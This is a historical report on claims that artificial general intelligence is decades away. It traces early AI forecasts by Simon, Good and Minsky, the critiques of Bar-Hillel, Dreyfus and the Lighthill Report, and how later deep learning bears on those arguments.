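# Claims that artificial general intelligence is decades away: the historical record and the evidence

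## What is being claimed, and the early optimism it answers

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Researchers have pursued it, under various names, since 1956, when the computer scientist John McCarthy and several colleagues met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that gave artificial intelligence its name. They started from the conjecture, recorded in the National Academy of Sciences' *John McCarthy* (2024), that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. McCarthy later said that the workshop accomplished little, but some of the field's founders expected machines to match people within ten to forty years. Since the mid-1960s, critics and AI researchers have argued that AGI is decades away or further, often citing the founders' missed dates as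 part of their evidence.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who dismisses the prospect of AGI may mean any of these:

- AGI is impossible. No computer, however people program it, could have the abilities in question.
- Current methods will not produce it. Somebody has to find a further idea first.
- It will not arrive by a stated date.
- The research is not worth the money.

Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others. Anyone can check a claim that gives a date once that date has passed. The claim about methods could be true even if AGI is close, since the missing idea might be found next year. The claim about money depends on what the research produces along the way, so a funder could reject it while believing that AGI is a century off.

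Someone can hold some of these claims without the others. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, doubted the existing methods and the near dates, but he did not argue that AGI was impossible or the research a waste. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, quotes him at length. In 1961 Shannon argued that if the brain is a machine, a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate it. He also suspected that pattern recognition and translation would need a different type of computer from any that then existed. Two years later he put machines smarter than people "a long way in the future", if they ever came. But he expected remarkable advances in AI programming within ten or twenty years, and he called the attempt to simulate networks of nerve cells important.

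### What the word covers, and how that moves the date

Surveys of researchers usually ask about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task at least as well and as cheaply as human workers. This is a harder target than AGI because it includes work like plumbing and nursing as well as intellectual work, and because the machines can't cost more than the people they would replace. AGI could therefore exist for years before HLMI did.

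In a 1960 essay, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted later dates for machines that could do a wider range of work. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) sets out his predictions. Simon thought machines would duplicate the brain's problem-solving within about a decade, so by 1970. He considered eyes, hands and legs much harder to duplicate. He allowed longer for machines able to perform every human function in an organisation, but still "much less than twenty-five years", which means before 1985.

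The meaning of AGI has also changed. In September 2026 OpenAI suggested that AGI had arrived, or was about to, with its model Astra. *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) separates two things that the term now mixes: how many kinds of task a system can handle, and how well it handles them. A pocket calculator does a narrow range of tasks at a superhuman level, while the first large language models, which are trained to predict text, did many kinds of task clumsily. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because such models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, who helped to establish the term, says that even current systems do not qualify, because a truly intelligent machine would not have to consume the whole internet to learn.

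A forecast of "no AGI before 2050" had failed by 2023 on the first view but is still open on Bach's. The definition at the start of this section falls between the two. It requires both breadth and work of a human standard, but sets no condition on how the machine learned.

In this report, "within a career" means within 40 years, about the time from finishing a doctorate to retirement. For a researcher who starts in 2026, that period ends in 2066.

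### The methods, and the swings in support for them

Symbolic AI was the main approach from the mid-1950s until the 1980s. Its programs apply hand-written rules to symbols. A theorem-proving program, for instance, starts from axioms and applies the permitted rules to get new statements until it reaches the one it wants. The problem is that the number of possible paths multiplies with each step. If each step offers 30 choices, there are 30⁴, or 810,000, possible sequences of four steps, and about 590 trillion of ten. Researchers call this growth the combinatorial explosion. They dealt with it mainly by using heuristics, rules of thumb that steer the search towards promising paths but may miss the best one.

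Expert systems, the commercial form of symbolic AI, flourished in the 1980s. Programmers interviewed a specialist, wrote down the specialist's knowledge as rules, and had a program apply them to new cases. One program, R1, configured orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, and by 1986 was saving the firm an estimated $40 million a year. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Muehlhauser concludes that the excitement was mostly about useful narrow products and had little to do with human-level machines. The market's later collapse disappointed investors in expert systems, but few people had based an AGI forecast on them.

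Deep learning has been the main approach to AI since about 2012. Engineers build a large network of simple units joined by numerical weights, rather than writing rules by hand. They give the network an example, measure the error in its output, and shift the weights slightly to reduce that error, then repeat this over enormous numbers of examples. Large language models are built this way. Researchers were already experimenting with small networks in the 1950s, but funding dwindled after 1969, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs of what simple versions could not do.

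An AI winter is a period in which funding and interest fall after results disappoint expectations. It reflects funders' judgment of the research, which can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. AI researchers introduced the phrase as a warning at a panel in 1984. Most accounts count two winters, the first from about 1974 to 1980 and the second from the late 1980s through much of the 1990s, but historians disagree about the dates. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser compares begin the first around 1973, when the US defence research agency DARPA cut its AI funding and a critical report led the British government to end its support at all but two universities. Others point to 1966, when an American committee found no working machine translation of general scientific text and the government cancelled funding for it. One historian, Nils Nilsson, dates the start of a boom to 1975, within the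 usual span of the first winter. The second winter was harder on researchers who hoped to build general intelligence. Ben Goertzel, who began promoting AGI in those years, told Musser that anyone who talked of building real thinking machines was considered "a nutcase".

### What the optimists predicted

On 14 November 1957 Simon addressed a banquet in Pittsburgh of operations researchers, who apply mathematics to planning and management. He had prepared the talk with Allen Newell, and it was published the next year as Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020) quotes it at length. Operations research had dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known procedure. Most of what executives decide is ill-structured, such as how to word a sick-leave policy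 or whether a school system is any good. Simon believed that heuristic programs had begun to handle these problems too, though he admitted that successful examples were "still very few". One program had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, and another, which he and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, discovered proofs of theorems.

From this he predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it; that computers would discover and prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued; and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs or of qualitative statements. He added that machines would come to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future". Only the last of these predictions is about general intelligence, and he put no date on it.

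The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), he jokingly offered forecasters the principle that they should never make negative predictions. Simon and Newell's *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958) summarised his opinion of their forecasts as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, forty years after the talk. Simon stood by his predictions. Langlois cites a 1994 interview in which Simon counted chess as his only miss, and said he was off by only a factor of four. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*), he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. That assessment is generous,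 because the deadline was part of the prediction and a factor of four turns ten years into forty.

Simon's best-known prediction, from 1960, is that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. Critics usually quote it without the surrounding text. The sentence opens with "technologically", and in the next one Simon turns to economics, where he expected people to keep an advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face service. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant human-level machines.

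In the essay that Langlois analyses, however, Simon argued that people would keep jobs even if machines were better at everything. He relied on comparative advantage, the principle that work goes to whoever is relatively better at it. If computers were a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation, he wrote, firms would employ fewer bookkeepers and more stenographers. He was consistently calm about employment, and in a 1966 letter to The New York Review of Books he insisted that economic institutions, not technology, set its level. The context therefore softens what Simon expected for employment but not what he expected of the machines. Read as a forecast of AGI by 1980, the line was wrong. It was never quite a forecast of HLMI, since firms that keep hiring people for a job presumably find them cheaper than machines.

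I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist, made bolder predictions but was more careful to say that he was guessing. In 1959 he predicted "a really useful artificial brain" in twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, or between about 1972 and 1989. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) wrote that engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could then match a baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a better one, after which science would advance explosively. He guessed that this would happen in 1978 and cost between $50 million and $5 billion. He derived the cost from the number of neurons in the human cortex but gave no derivation for the date, and he allowed that machine intelligence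 might have a ceiling well below the human level. By 1970 he had moved his guess to 1994, give or take ten years, which lengthened the expected wait from 16 years to 24.

In 1961, Marvin Minsky of MIT said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within his generation's lifetime. He was 33 at the time and died in 2016. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation, a period that ended in the 1990s.

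The failed forecasts came from a handful of prominent people, and many other informed people were unconvinced at the time. At a 1961 panel, Minsky suggested that the IBM 704, a 1950s computer, might be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it had more memory, though he doubted it. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked, "how long do we have to wait? Will I live so long?" Muehlhauser points out that most early publications in the field gave no timetable. Researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one. Only five of the 65 published forecasts in one collection were made by the earliest AI scientists before 1971. According to AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism*, the computer scientists who answered a 1972 survey were not especially optimistic.

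### The quotation in *Life*

The most extravagant early forecast is probably not genuine. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine feature about a robot at the Stanford Research Institute, quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being. The machine would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and within months of starting to educate itself it would reach genius level.

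Minsky denied having said it. According to the histories Muehlhauser consulted, he wrote a long rebuttal soon after publication, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the article's direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and that his team had demonstrated nothing for Darrach because they were changing computer systems throughout his visit. The article's errors also give reason to doubt it. Darrach misspelled the name of the robot, Shakey, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He wrote that the machine could explore the moon for months without instructions from earth, but according to a later historian, it could barely navigate a straight corridor.

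Minsky may still have said something of the kind. Muehlhauser could not find a copy of the rebuttal, and Minsky was certainly an optimist, having written "within a generation" three years earlier. But the quotation comes from a single, unreliable source, and Minsky disowned it. The remark "give us 15 years", which Darrach attributed to Minsky's colleagues, has the same weakness.

Minsky later said that at the time he had really shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system might take anywhere from four to four hundred years. The earliest version of the remark that Muehlhauser could trace is from 1977, when a journalist quoted McCarthy as saying "five to 500 years". Counted from 1977, that range runs from 1982 to 2477, so a young researcher could not use it to judge whether AGI would come within a career. McCarthy thought the date depended on conceptual breakthroughs that nobody could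 schedule. He said the field needed 1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project, and that the Einsteins had to come first. He may have been less cautious earlier. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

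## Hubert Dreyfus, 1965: early successes will not lead to general intelligence

Muehlhauser considers Hubert Dreyfus, who taught philosophy at MIT, the most substantive of AI's early critics. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus argued that the first programs had succeeded only at tasks people can do without the abilities they rely on in everyday life, and that more programming of the same kind would not supply those abilities. He gave no date for general intelligence. He drew part of his case from machine translation, where the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had reached a similar conclusion five years earlier.

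### The box in the pen

In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, Bar-Hillel (1960) told of a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finds it, followed by the sentence "The box was in the pen." If "pen" can mean only a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play, anyone who knows English picks the enclosure without noticing the choice. Most languages have separate words for the two meanings, so a translation program has to choose too, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do it.

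Grammar can't settle which meaning of "pen" is intended, because both readings are grammatical. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum started much of the research on machine translation, had suggested that a program could determine a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works only for readers who already know something about the world. A toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen but small enough to fit in a playpen. These sizes weren't in the story or in any dictionary that a machine could use. He also gave the examples "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen". A program that chooses the writing instrument whenever "inkstand" is nearby gets the first right and the second wrong.

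Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and in one sense people know infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People don't store all these facts but infer them when they need them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might make the same inferences, but nobody had seriously proposed how to get it to make them when a person would.

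That describes the state of research in 1960 well, but it is a poor argument about every imaginable program, and Bar-Hillel wavered between the two claims. In the same paper he said only that fully automatic translation of high quality would not come "in the foreseeable future". Bar-Hillel (1962) then counted himself among a minority who were fairly certain that automatic translation would never approach the work of qualified translators, even on scientific texts.

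Bar-Hillel also explained why the field looked closer to success than it was. If a program settles sixteen words of a twenty-word Russian sentence and leaves three possible renderings for each of the other four, about eighty translations remain (3⁴ is 81), out of tens of thousands at the start. The four remaining words are the hard ones, even though most of the work seems done. People who expect the last fifth of a task to take a quarter as much effort as the first four-fifths commit what he called the "80% fallacy", a name he borrowed. He advised keeping a human editor. The contents page of his longer survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), lists partly mechanised, high-quality commercial translation as attainable in the near future.

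### What ALPAC found, and what happened to translation

The verdict of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) led the American government to cancel its translation funding in 1966. John Pierce, the Bell Labs director who had asked Minsky whether he would live long enough to see intelligent machines, chaired the committee. Pierce (1965) defined machine translation as turning machine-readable text into useful text in another language with no human translating or editing. He wrote that nobody had translated general scientific text by that standard, and cited as evidence the Georgetown project, which had already had eight years of work. Nelson (1967), reporting on the finding for *Science*, quotes the committee's forecast that no such translation was "in immediate prospect".

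The ALPAC committee therefore made a claim only about the present and the near future, not about what would eventually be possible. ALPAC (1966) recommended research on language and better machine aids for human translators. According to Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, the report ended substantial American funding for machine translation for some twenty years, and the public and other scientists took from it the stronger message that machine translation was hopeless.

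Present-day language models generally interpret "pen" in Bar-Hillel's sentence as a playpen. They may have learned that answer from textbooks, which have repeated the sentence for decades, but they usually interpret new sentences of the same type correctly too. Nobody gave them an encyclopedia of relative sizes, but training favours this knowledge because a network that has picked up which objects fit inside which others is better at predicting the next word. Weaver's idea of using neighbouring words to choose a meaning turned out to be workable, once the program had first learned from an enormous amount of other text.

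Bar-Hillel had allowed for this in a passage that Dreyfus quotes, where he doubted that machines would ever translate consistently well unless their programs enabled them to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word". His claim about imaginable programs was wrong, but people still check the output where a mistake would be costly, as he recommended.

### Early success, then stagnation

Dreyfus came to the subject through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist at the research organisation RAND. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND recruited Dreyfus as a philosophical consultant to evaluate Newell and Simon's AI work. He found that in most of the field, a dramatic early result on an easy version of a problem was followed by diminishing returns.

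| Area | Early result | Position in 1965, according to Dreyfus | Human ability he thought was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion | Chess programs played legal but poor games, and one lost to a ten-year-old novice | Fringe consciousness |
| Problem solving | Newell, Shaw and Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of 52 theorems | Newell admitted that most problems in organising such programs remained unsolved | Telling the essential from the inessential |
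| Translation | Mechanical dictionaries replaced words one at a time | After about $16 million of government money, programs could not choose meanings from context | Tolerance of ambiguity |
| Pattern recognition | Programs read hand-sent Morse code and hand-printed letters | Programmers still supplied most of the features to look for | A combination of the other three |

Pattern recognition does not fit this sequence well, because Dreyfus says it had no simple early successes. In the other areas he judged the results against the researchers' own expectations, which was fair. In 1960, for example, a researcher who had written a geometry program said that few experts doubted that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but this did not happen. Specialists in machine translation had reached similar conclusions to Dreyfus without drawing on philosophy.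 Oettinger (1963), who had produced the first mechanical dictionary, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

### The abilities he said were missing

To show that the method had reached its limit, Dreyfus had to explain why the programs were stuck, not just show that they had fallen behind schedule. He looked for an explanation in how people do the same tasks.

Dreyfus's example of fringe consciousness is a chess player thinking aloud, who remarks that one of his opponent's pieces is undefended and then works through the moves that might exploit it. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out", and a program can do it. Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that people consider fewer than a hundred positions before a move, so the player can't have noticed the piece by checking everything on the board. Dreyfus thought that cues from the whole board, which the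 player never considers one by one, make some part of it look promising. He compared these cues to the ticking of a clock, which people notice only when it stops.

The second ability is seeing what matters in a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon had written a program that planned its proofs in logic by setting small details aside. Before it could run, they had to sort its twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones. Dreyfus pointed out that the researchers had supplied this insight themselves before the program began its search.

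Tolerance of ambiguity means settling a meaning only as far as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one distance when said to a child in a crowd and another when one scientist says it to a colleague at Los Alamos, and neither listener needs an exact figure. People also recognise a painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one, without a list of features that every Cézanne shares. Dreyfus thought this kind of recognition required all three abilities at once.

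He then made a more general argument. A program that bets on horses, for example, can use each horse's age, jockey and past results. But a horse might be allergic to goldenrod, or its jockey might have just quarrelled with the owner, and such possibilities are endless. The program would never finish checking them all, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

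Seymour Papert, Dreyfus's colleague at MIT and Minsky's co-author on the limits of simple neural networks, replied in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968) that people miss such facts too. A machine that must never overlook anything relevant would have to be better than any human being, and nobody had promised that. This answers the claim that a machine could not equal people at betting, but it does not explain how people so often find the relevant fact without checking all the others. No program of the 1960s could do that outside a narrow task.

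### The first-step fallacy

Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, who edited the field's first well-known anthology, defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that, by this definition, the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards flight to the moon. He was objecting to the first-step fallacy, which is assuming that success on a simple version of a problem is progress towards solving the full problem. The name does not appear in the 1965 paper. In *A History of First Step Fallacies*, Dreyfus (2012) credits it to Bar-Hillel and adds that the mistake lies in assuming from the start that there will be a successful last step.

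In a 1982 article that Muehlhauser quotes, *Fortune* magazine named the combinatorial explosion as the usual obstacle to the next step. Muehlhauser also cites the computer designer Danny Hillis's recollections of MIT's AI laboratory. Hillis found it in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. When he joined as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the methods behind the simple demonstrations did not seem to work on larger problems.

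Dreyfus is right that an early success doesn't establish that the same method will go all the way. It doesn't establish that the method will fail, either, since early progress can look the same in both cases. The feeble chess programs of the 1950s looked ahead through possible moves and scored the resulting positions. Deep Blue did the same, with far better hardware and much refinement, when it beat Kasparov in 1997. The method reached the goal Simon had named for it, though it did not lead to general intelligence.

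### Papert's reply and the chess match

Papert replied in an internal memo and made no effort to be polite. He complained that the conclusions were those of his "maiden Aunt Agatha", with worse reasons. He also raised several substantial objections.

One objection was that Dreyfus took the failure of a particular method as evidence that no method could succeed. He had argued, for example, that even if a machine could store every relevant fact, it could never search such a list in time to understand a sentence. Papert pointed out that Dreyfus seemed to know only one way of finding an item, going through the list from the top. Another objection was that Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the tiny machines of the first decade of computing, and never asked what one with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Both objections look stronger now than they could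 have in 1968, because a language model doesn't search a list of facts, and its abilities depend heavily on the size of the network and the amount of computation used to train it.

Papert applied the point about scale to Dreyfus's claim that checkers could be programmed but chess mostly could not. A checkers position offers about 7 legal moves on average and a chess position about 30. Looking six moves ahead therefore means considering about 118,000 sequences in checkers (7⁶) and 729 million in chess (30⁶). The difference is large but one of degree, and faster machines and better ways of discarding poor moves can reduce it.

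Papert was less convincing when he denied that AI had stagnated. He compared it to aviation, where the pioneers built whole aeroplanes and later engineers solved specialised problems that an outsider might not recognise as progress. He was right that Dreyfus relied on old papers from anthologies. But according to the histories Muehlhauser read, most AI researchers had begun to realise by the early to mid-1970s how hard it would be to build human-level machines. In a 1973 report to the British government, James Lighthill judged the field a disappointment.

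Dreyfus played the chess match while his second paper was in press at the *Review of Metaphysics*, which published it in September 1967. Papert had arranged for him to play a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, and Dreyfus lost badly. The newsletter *SIGART* then printed the game under a line from the 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been stating a fact about the programs of the time and had made no prediction.

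Dreyfus was right about that sentence, which is in the present tense, but other parts of the paper make predictions. He wrote that programs which discard unpromising moves would always lose some games that people could win, and he put chess among the activities that digital computers could handle "to only a small extent". He conceded that only experiment would show how far faster machines could go, but he thought the limit was near. Papert asked whether Greenblatt's program counted as a significant development. If Dreyfus said no, he was demanding more than ordinary human competence. If he said yes, his way of locating the limit had already failed once, which left no reason to trust it elsewhere.

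### Symbolic programs and digital computers

Much of the disagreement about Dreyfus arises because he did not separate his claim that symbolic programs would not reach general intelligence from his claim that digital computers would not.

Dreyfus's claim about symbolic programs has held up well. He expected progress on problems that people can state completely and solve by calculation, and expert systems such as R1, which configured computer orders, succeeded on tasks of roughly that type. Symbolic programs never acquired an ordinary adult's ability to follow a conversation or to see which facts matter in a new situation. The main exception is chess, where Deep Blue won by examining far more positions than any human player could consider. People do play differently, as Dreyfus said, but he was wrong to think that a machine would need to play as they do.

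In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus sorted the beliefs behind symbolic AI into four assumptions:

- Biological: the brain works through discrete operations, like a set of on-off switches.
- Psychological: the mind works by applying formal rules to pieces of information.
- Epistemological: people can express all knowledge in formal rules, which a machine could then follow.
- Ontological: the world consists of separate facts, which separate symbols can represent.

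Dreyfus rejected all four assumptions. He had already attacked the biological one in the 1965 paper by quoting a physiologist who described the typical junction between nerve cells as a complex analogue device. Deep learning depends on none of them. A neural network follows formal rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, and no programmer has to write down what "pen" means. So someone could accept everything Dreyfus said about the assumptions and still expect a digital computer to reach AGI.

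Dreyfus did not draw that conclusion. He accepted that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and therefore that a digital computer with enough memory and time could simulate it. But nobody knew the equations, and solving them for even the simplest reaction would take far too long. For the long run he put his hopes in "non-digital automata". Muehlhauser attributes such remarks to sloppy language and thinks that by "digital computer" Dreyfus meant one running symbolic programs. Some passages make more sense on that reading, but others are hard to explain that way, including a footnote in which Dreyfus contends that machines able to handle everyday language "could not be digital computers", and his summary, where he says real progress awaits computers "of an entirely different sort".

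As written, Dreyfus's claim about digital computers was wrong. Neural networks run on digital chips, and they now do much of what he said such machines could not. His argument about context shows his mistake. The meaning of each word depends on the words around it, whose meanings depend on it in turn, so a program that must fix one meaning before it can fix the next goes round in a circle. Language models avoid this by giving each word a provisional set of numbers and repeatedly adjusting it based on other words in the passage. This is close to the gradual narrowing of meaning that Dreyfus described in people.

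Dreyfus considered only two routes, writing the rules down or simulating the brain's chemistry, and training a network is a third. He knew of an early example, a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler that generated and tested its own features for recognising patterns. But it handled only five letters, and he dismissed it as another case of brute-force enumeration. Later he took learning machines more seriously. In an essay with his brother, he contrasted the symbolic school, which took problem solving as its model of intelligence, with a rival school that simulated networks of nerve cells and took learning as its model.

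Researchers disagree about how far present systems have the abilities on his list. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of course slides, Wollowski (2024) revisited the four areas and judged that neural networks outperformed people in all of them except problem solving. This is one lecturer's opinion, based on a generous standard for outperforming people, and language models have since become much better at solving problems. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, however, argue that these models still lack abilities that general intelligence requires.

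### Was he right?

Before reading the 1965 paper, Muehlhauser expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors. Pamela McCorduck's history of the field had given him the impression that Dreyfus argued poorly, knew little about the state of AI and deserved to be ignored. After reading the paper, he concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were "largely correct, for roughly the right reasons", which he found impressive in hindsight. He also found that AI researchers had barely answered the paper and that those who did often misrepresented it, though Brey records that Newell and Simon criticised it vigorously.

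McCorduck's view is partly right. Papert caught Dreyfus in technical mistakes, and Dreyfus was proved wrong about computer chess within two years. But he was more accurate than the people he criticised about whether the methods of 1965 would soon produce general intelligence. AGI had still not arrived by 2005, forty years later. However, Dreyfus had told researchers to wait for a different type of machine, and the advance that did most to overcome his objections came from training networks on digital computers.

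## James Lighthill, 1973: the report that judged the field a disappointment

Dreyfus was an outside critic with no say over anyone's budget. Seven years later, James Lighthill was advising the Science Research Council (SRC), the main funder of scientific research in British universities. He was a professor of applied mathematics at Cambridge, famous for his work on fluid flow, and had never worked on AI.

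The Science Research Council (SRC) was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and the groups at Edinburgh and Sussex wanted expensive American computers. Its chairman, Brian Flowers, would normally have appointed a panel of experts, but according to a *Times* article reprinted in SIGART (1973), he did not think he could find a dispassionate one. So he asked one outsider, James Lighthill, for a personal review.

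Lighthill spent two months on the report. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, found from Lighthill's papers that he charged for 39 days' work at £12.60 a day, and that the Science Research Council (SRC) gave him a "preliminary steer" about the direction of the supposedly independent report. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, suggests that the SRC was worried about the cost of the computers. But Agar also shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research is closely tied to practical problems, so he would probably have been hard on AI even without the steer.

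Lighthill finished the report in July 1972. The Science Research Council published it in 1973, leaving out his comments on particular British projects and adding four replies. The volume is now known as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

### Automation, the brain and the bridge

Lighthill divided AI by its long-term purposes. Category A was advanced automation, and category C was the use of computers to study the brain. He put category B between them, and the letter stood for both "bridge" and "building robots". He used "robot" to mean any machine or program that imitates human abilities without doing a useful job in a person's place, so a chess program counted as one.

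| Category | Purpose | What he credited | What disappointed him |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced automation | Replace people in particular industrial, military or scientific tasks | DENDRAL, a program that worked out chemical structures from laboratory data; new programming languages | Speech recognition and, above all, machine translation |
| Computer study of the brain | Build and test theories in neurobiology and psychology | Models that exposed unworkable psychological theories | The most general theories |
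| The bridge | Imitate abilities such as language and hand-eye coordination, and so help the other two | Ingenious programs for games and table-top puzzles | Robots that struggled to tell simple objects apart; general problem-solving programs |

Lighthill compared automation research with ordinary engineering, which was often better. A British firm had already used conventional control methods to build an automatic landing system for aircraft, and had convinced the regulator that the system would fail less than once in ten million landings.

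Lighthill thought both automation and brain research deserved support, but he saw no reason to treat AI as one field without work bridging the two. He found the results of that work so discouraging that he doubted "the whole concept of AI as an integrated field of research".

### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill blamed the disappointments on one general cause, the combinatorial explosion. If a program has 10 options at each step, five steps give 10⁵, or 100,000, possible sequences, and a computer that checks a million sequences a second can try them all in a tenth of a second. Fifteen steps give 10¹⁵, and the same computer needs about 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster would finish in under twelve days, but would need about 32 years for eighteen steps. The thousandfold increase in speed allows only three more steps in the same time, which is why Lighthill said that the explosion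 rapidly cancels out gains in computing power.

Lighthill applied the same reasoning to knowledge. A program with general abilities needs a large store of facts and has to find the ones useful together. Five facts can be chosen from 100 in about 75 million ways, and from 1,000 in about 8 trillion. Adding the knowledge a general program needs therefore makes its search much harder.

Heuristics could reduce the search, but Lighthill thought they depended on what people had learned from solving one type of problem. In computer chess, people had designed the formula for scoring positions, and the computer contributed speed and reliability. In his view, a program could therefore succeed in a narrow field by relying on its designers' intelligence, but a general program would have too many possibilities to search.

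The hardest case for Lighthill's argument was a program by Terry Winograd of MIT that conversed in English about coloured blocks on an imaginary table. Lighthill admired it enough to add a postscript about it. But a large computer and very sophisticated programming were barely enough for a slow conversation about blocks, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to prevent the same methods from working on much wider subjects.

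### What he forecast

Some able scientists had written to Lighthill that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with as much knowledge as a person, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. He contrasted this with the view of "students of all this work", who considered it "unrealistic to expect highly generalised systems" that could handle a large body of knowledge effectively, while learning or organising themselves, "to be developed in the 20th century". Lighthill attributed this forecast to others but clearly agreed with it, since he wrote that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

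Lighthill predicted that AI would split up over the next twenty-five years, to about 1997. Automation research would join engineering and other fields of application, computer models of the brain would join psychology and neurobiology, and both would make substantial progress. Work on general robots would keep disappointing people and lose first its prestige and then its funding. He refused to speculate about anything after 2000, so he did not claim that general machine intelligence was impossible.

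### The replies

Most of the AI researchers who replied objected to the three categories. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, wrote that category B should stand for basic research, which looks for mechanisms that could produce intelligent behaviour, whether or not brains use them or industry wants them. Donald Michie, whose Edinburgh group built robots, compared a robot to a wind tunnel. Engineers build wind tunnels to test ideas in aerodynamics, and aerodynamics, rather than the tunnel, connects aircraft design with the study of birds. McCarthy similarly objected in his 1974 *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the categories had no place for AI's main scientific work, the study of information and problem solving in their own right.

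They were right about what researchers were trying to do, and Lighthill had given no reason why it was not worth studying. But the categories were more familiar to the field than Michie suggested. Agar points out that Michie himself, in an earlier report to the SRC, had drawn AI as two areas joined by a bridge with a question mark on it. General problem-solving programs also performed badly, however the research was classified.

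The other two replies were friendlier to Lighthill. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, basically agreed with him and doubted that AI had invented all the programming techniques Sutherland credited to it. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, who worked on the brain at Edinburgh, agreed that AI's main value was in explaining human thought, and suggested the name "cognitive science" for that work. Bushell puts him firmly on Lighthill's side, though Longuet-Higgins also expressed some sympathy in his printed reply for Sutherland's idea of basic research.

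McCarthy answered that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that a heuristic usually meant a device for reducing it. The arithmetic supports him. If a program can narrow the ten options at each step to two, fifteen steps leave 2¹⁵ (32,768) sequences, which the computer in the earlier example could check in a thirtieth of a second.

Knowing which options to rule out is difficult. Sutherland admitted that nobody could yet see how to make a program create its own heuristics, and said only that it was too early to know how far or how soon they might overcome the combinatorial explosion. McCarthy thought researchers first had to find better ways of representing knowledge in a computer. Their objection refutes any claim that the explosion makes general intelligence impossible, but it is weak against a forecast that ended in 2000, because neither had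 a method for getting general programs to work by then.

McCarthy also corrected Lighthill about chess. Experiments had shown that programs usually lost because they failed to examine the right line of play, and only rarely because they scored a position wrongly. McCarthy had bet £250 that programs would play better than an experienced amateur by 1978, and wrote that he would be disappointed but not extremely surprised to lose, which he did. He also criticized his own field, where he thought too many researchers reported getting a computer to do something new without explaining how the program worked.

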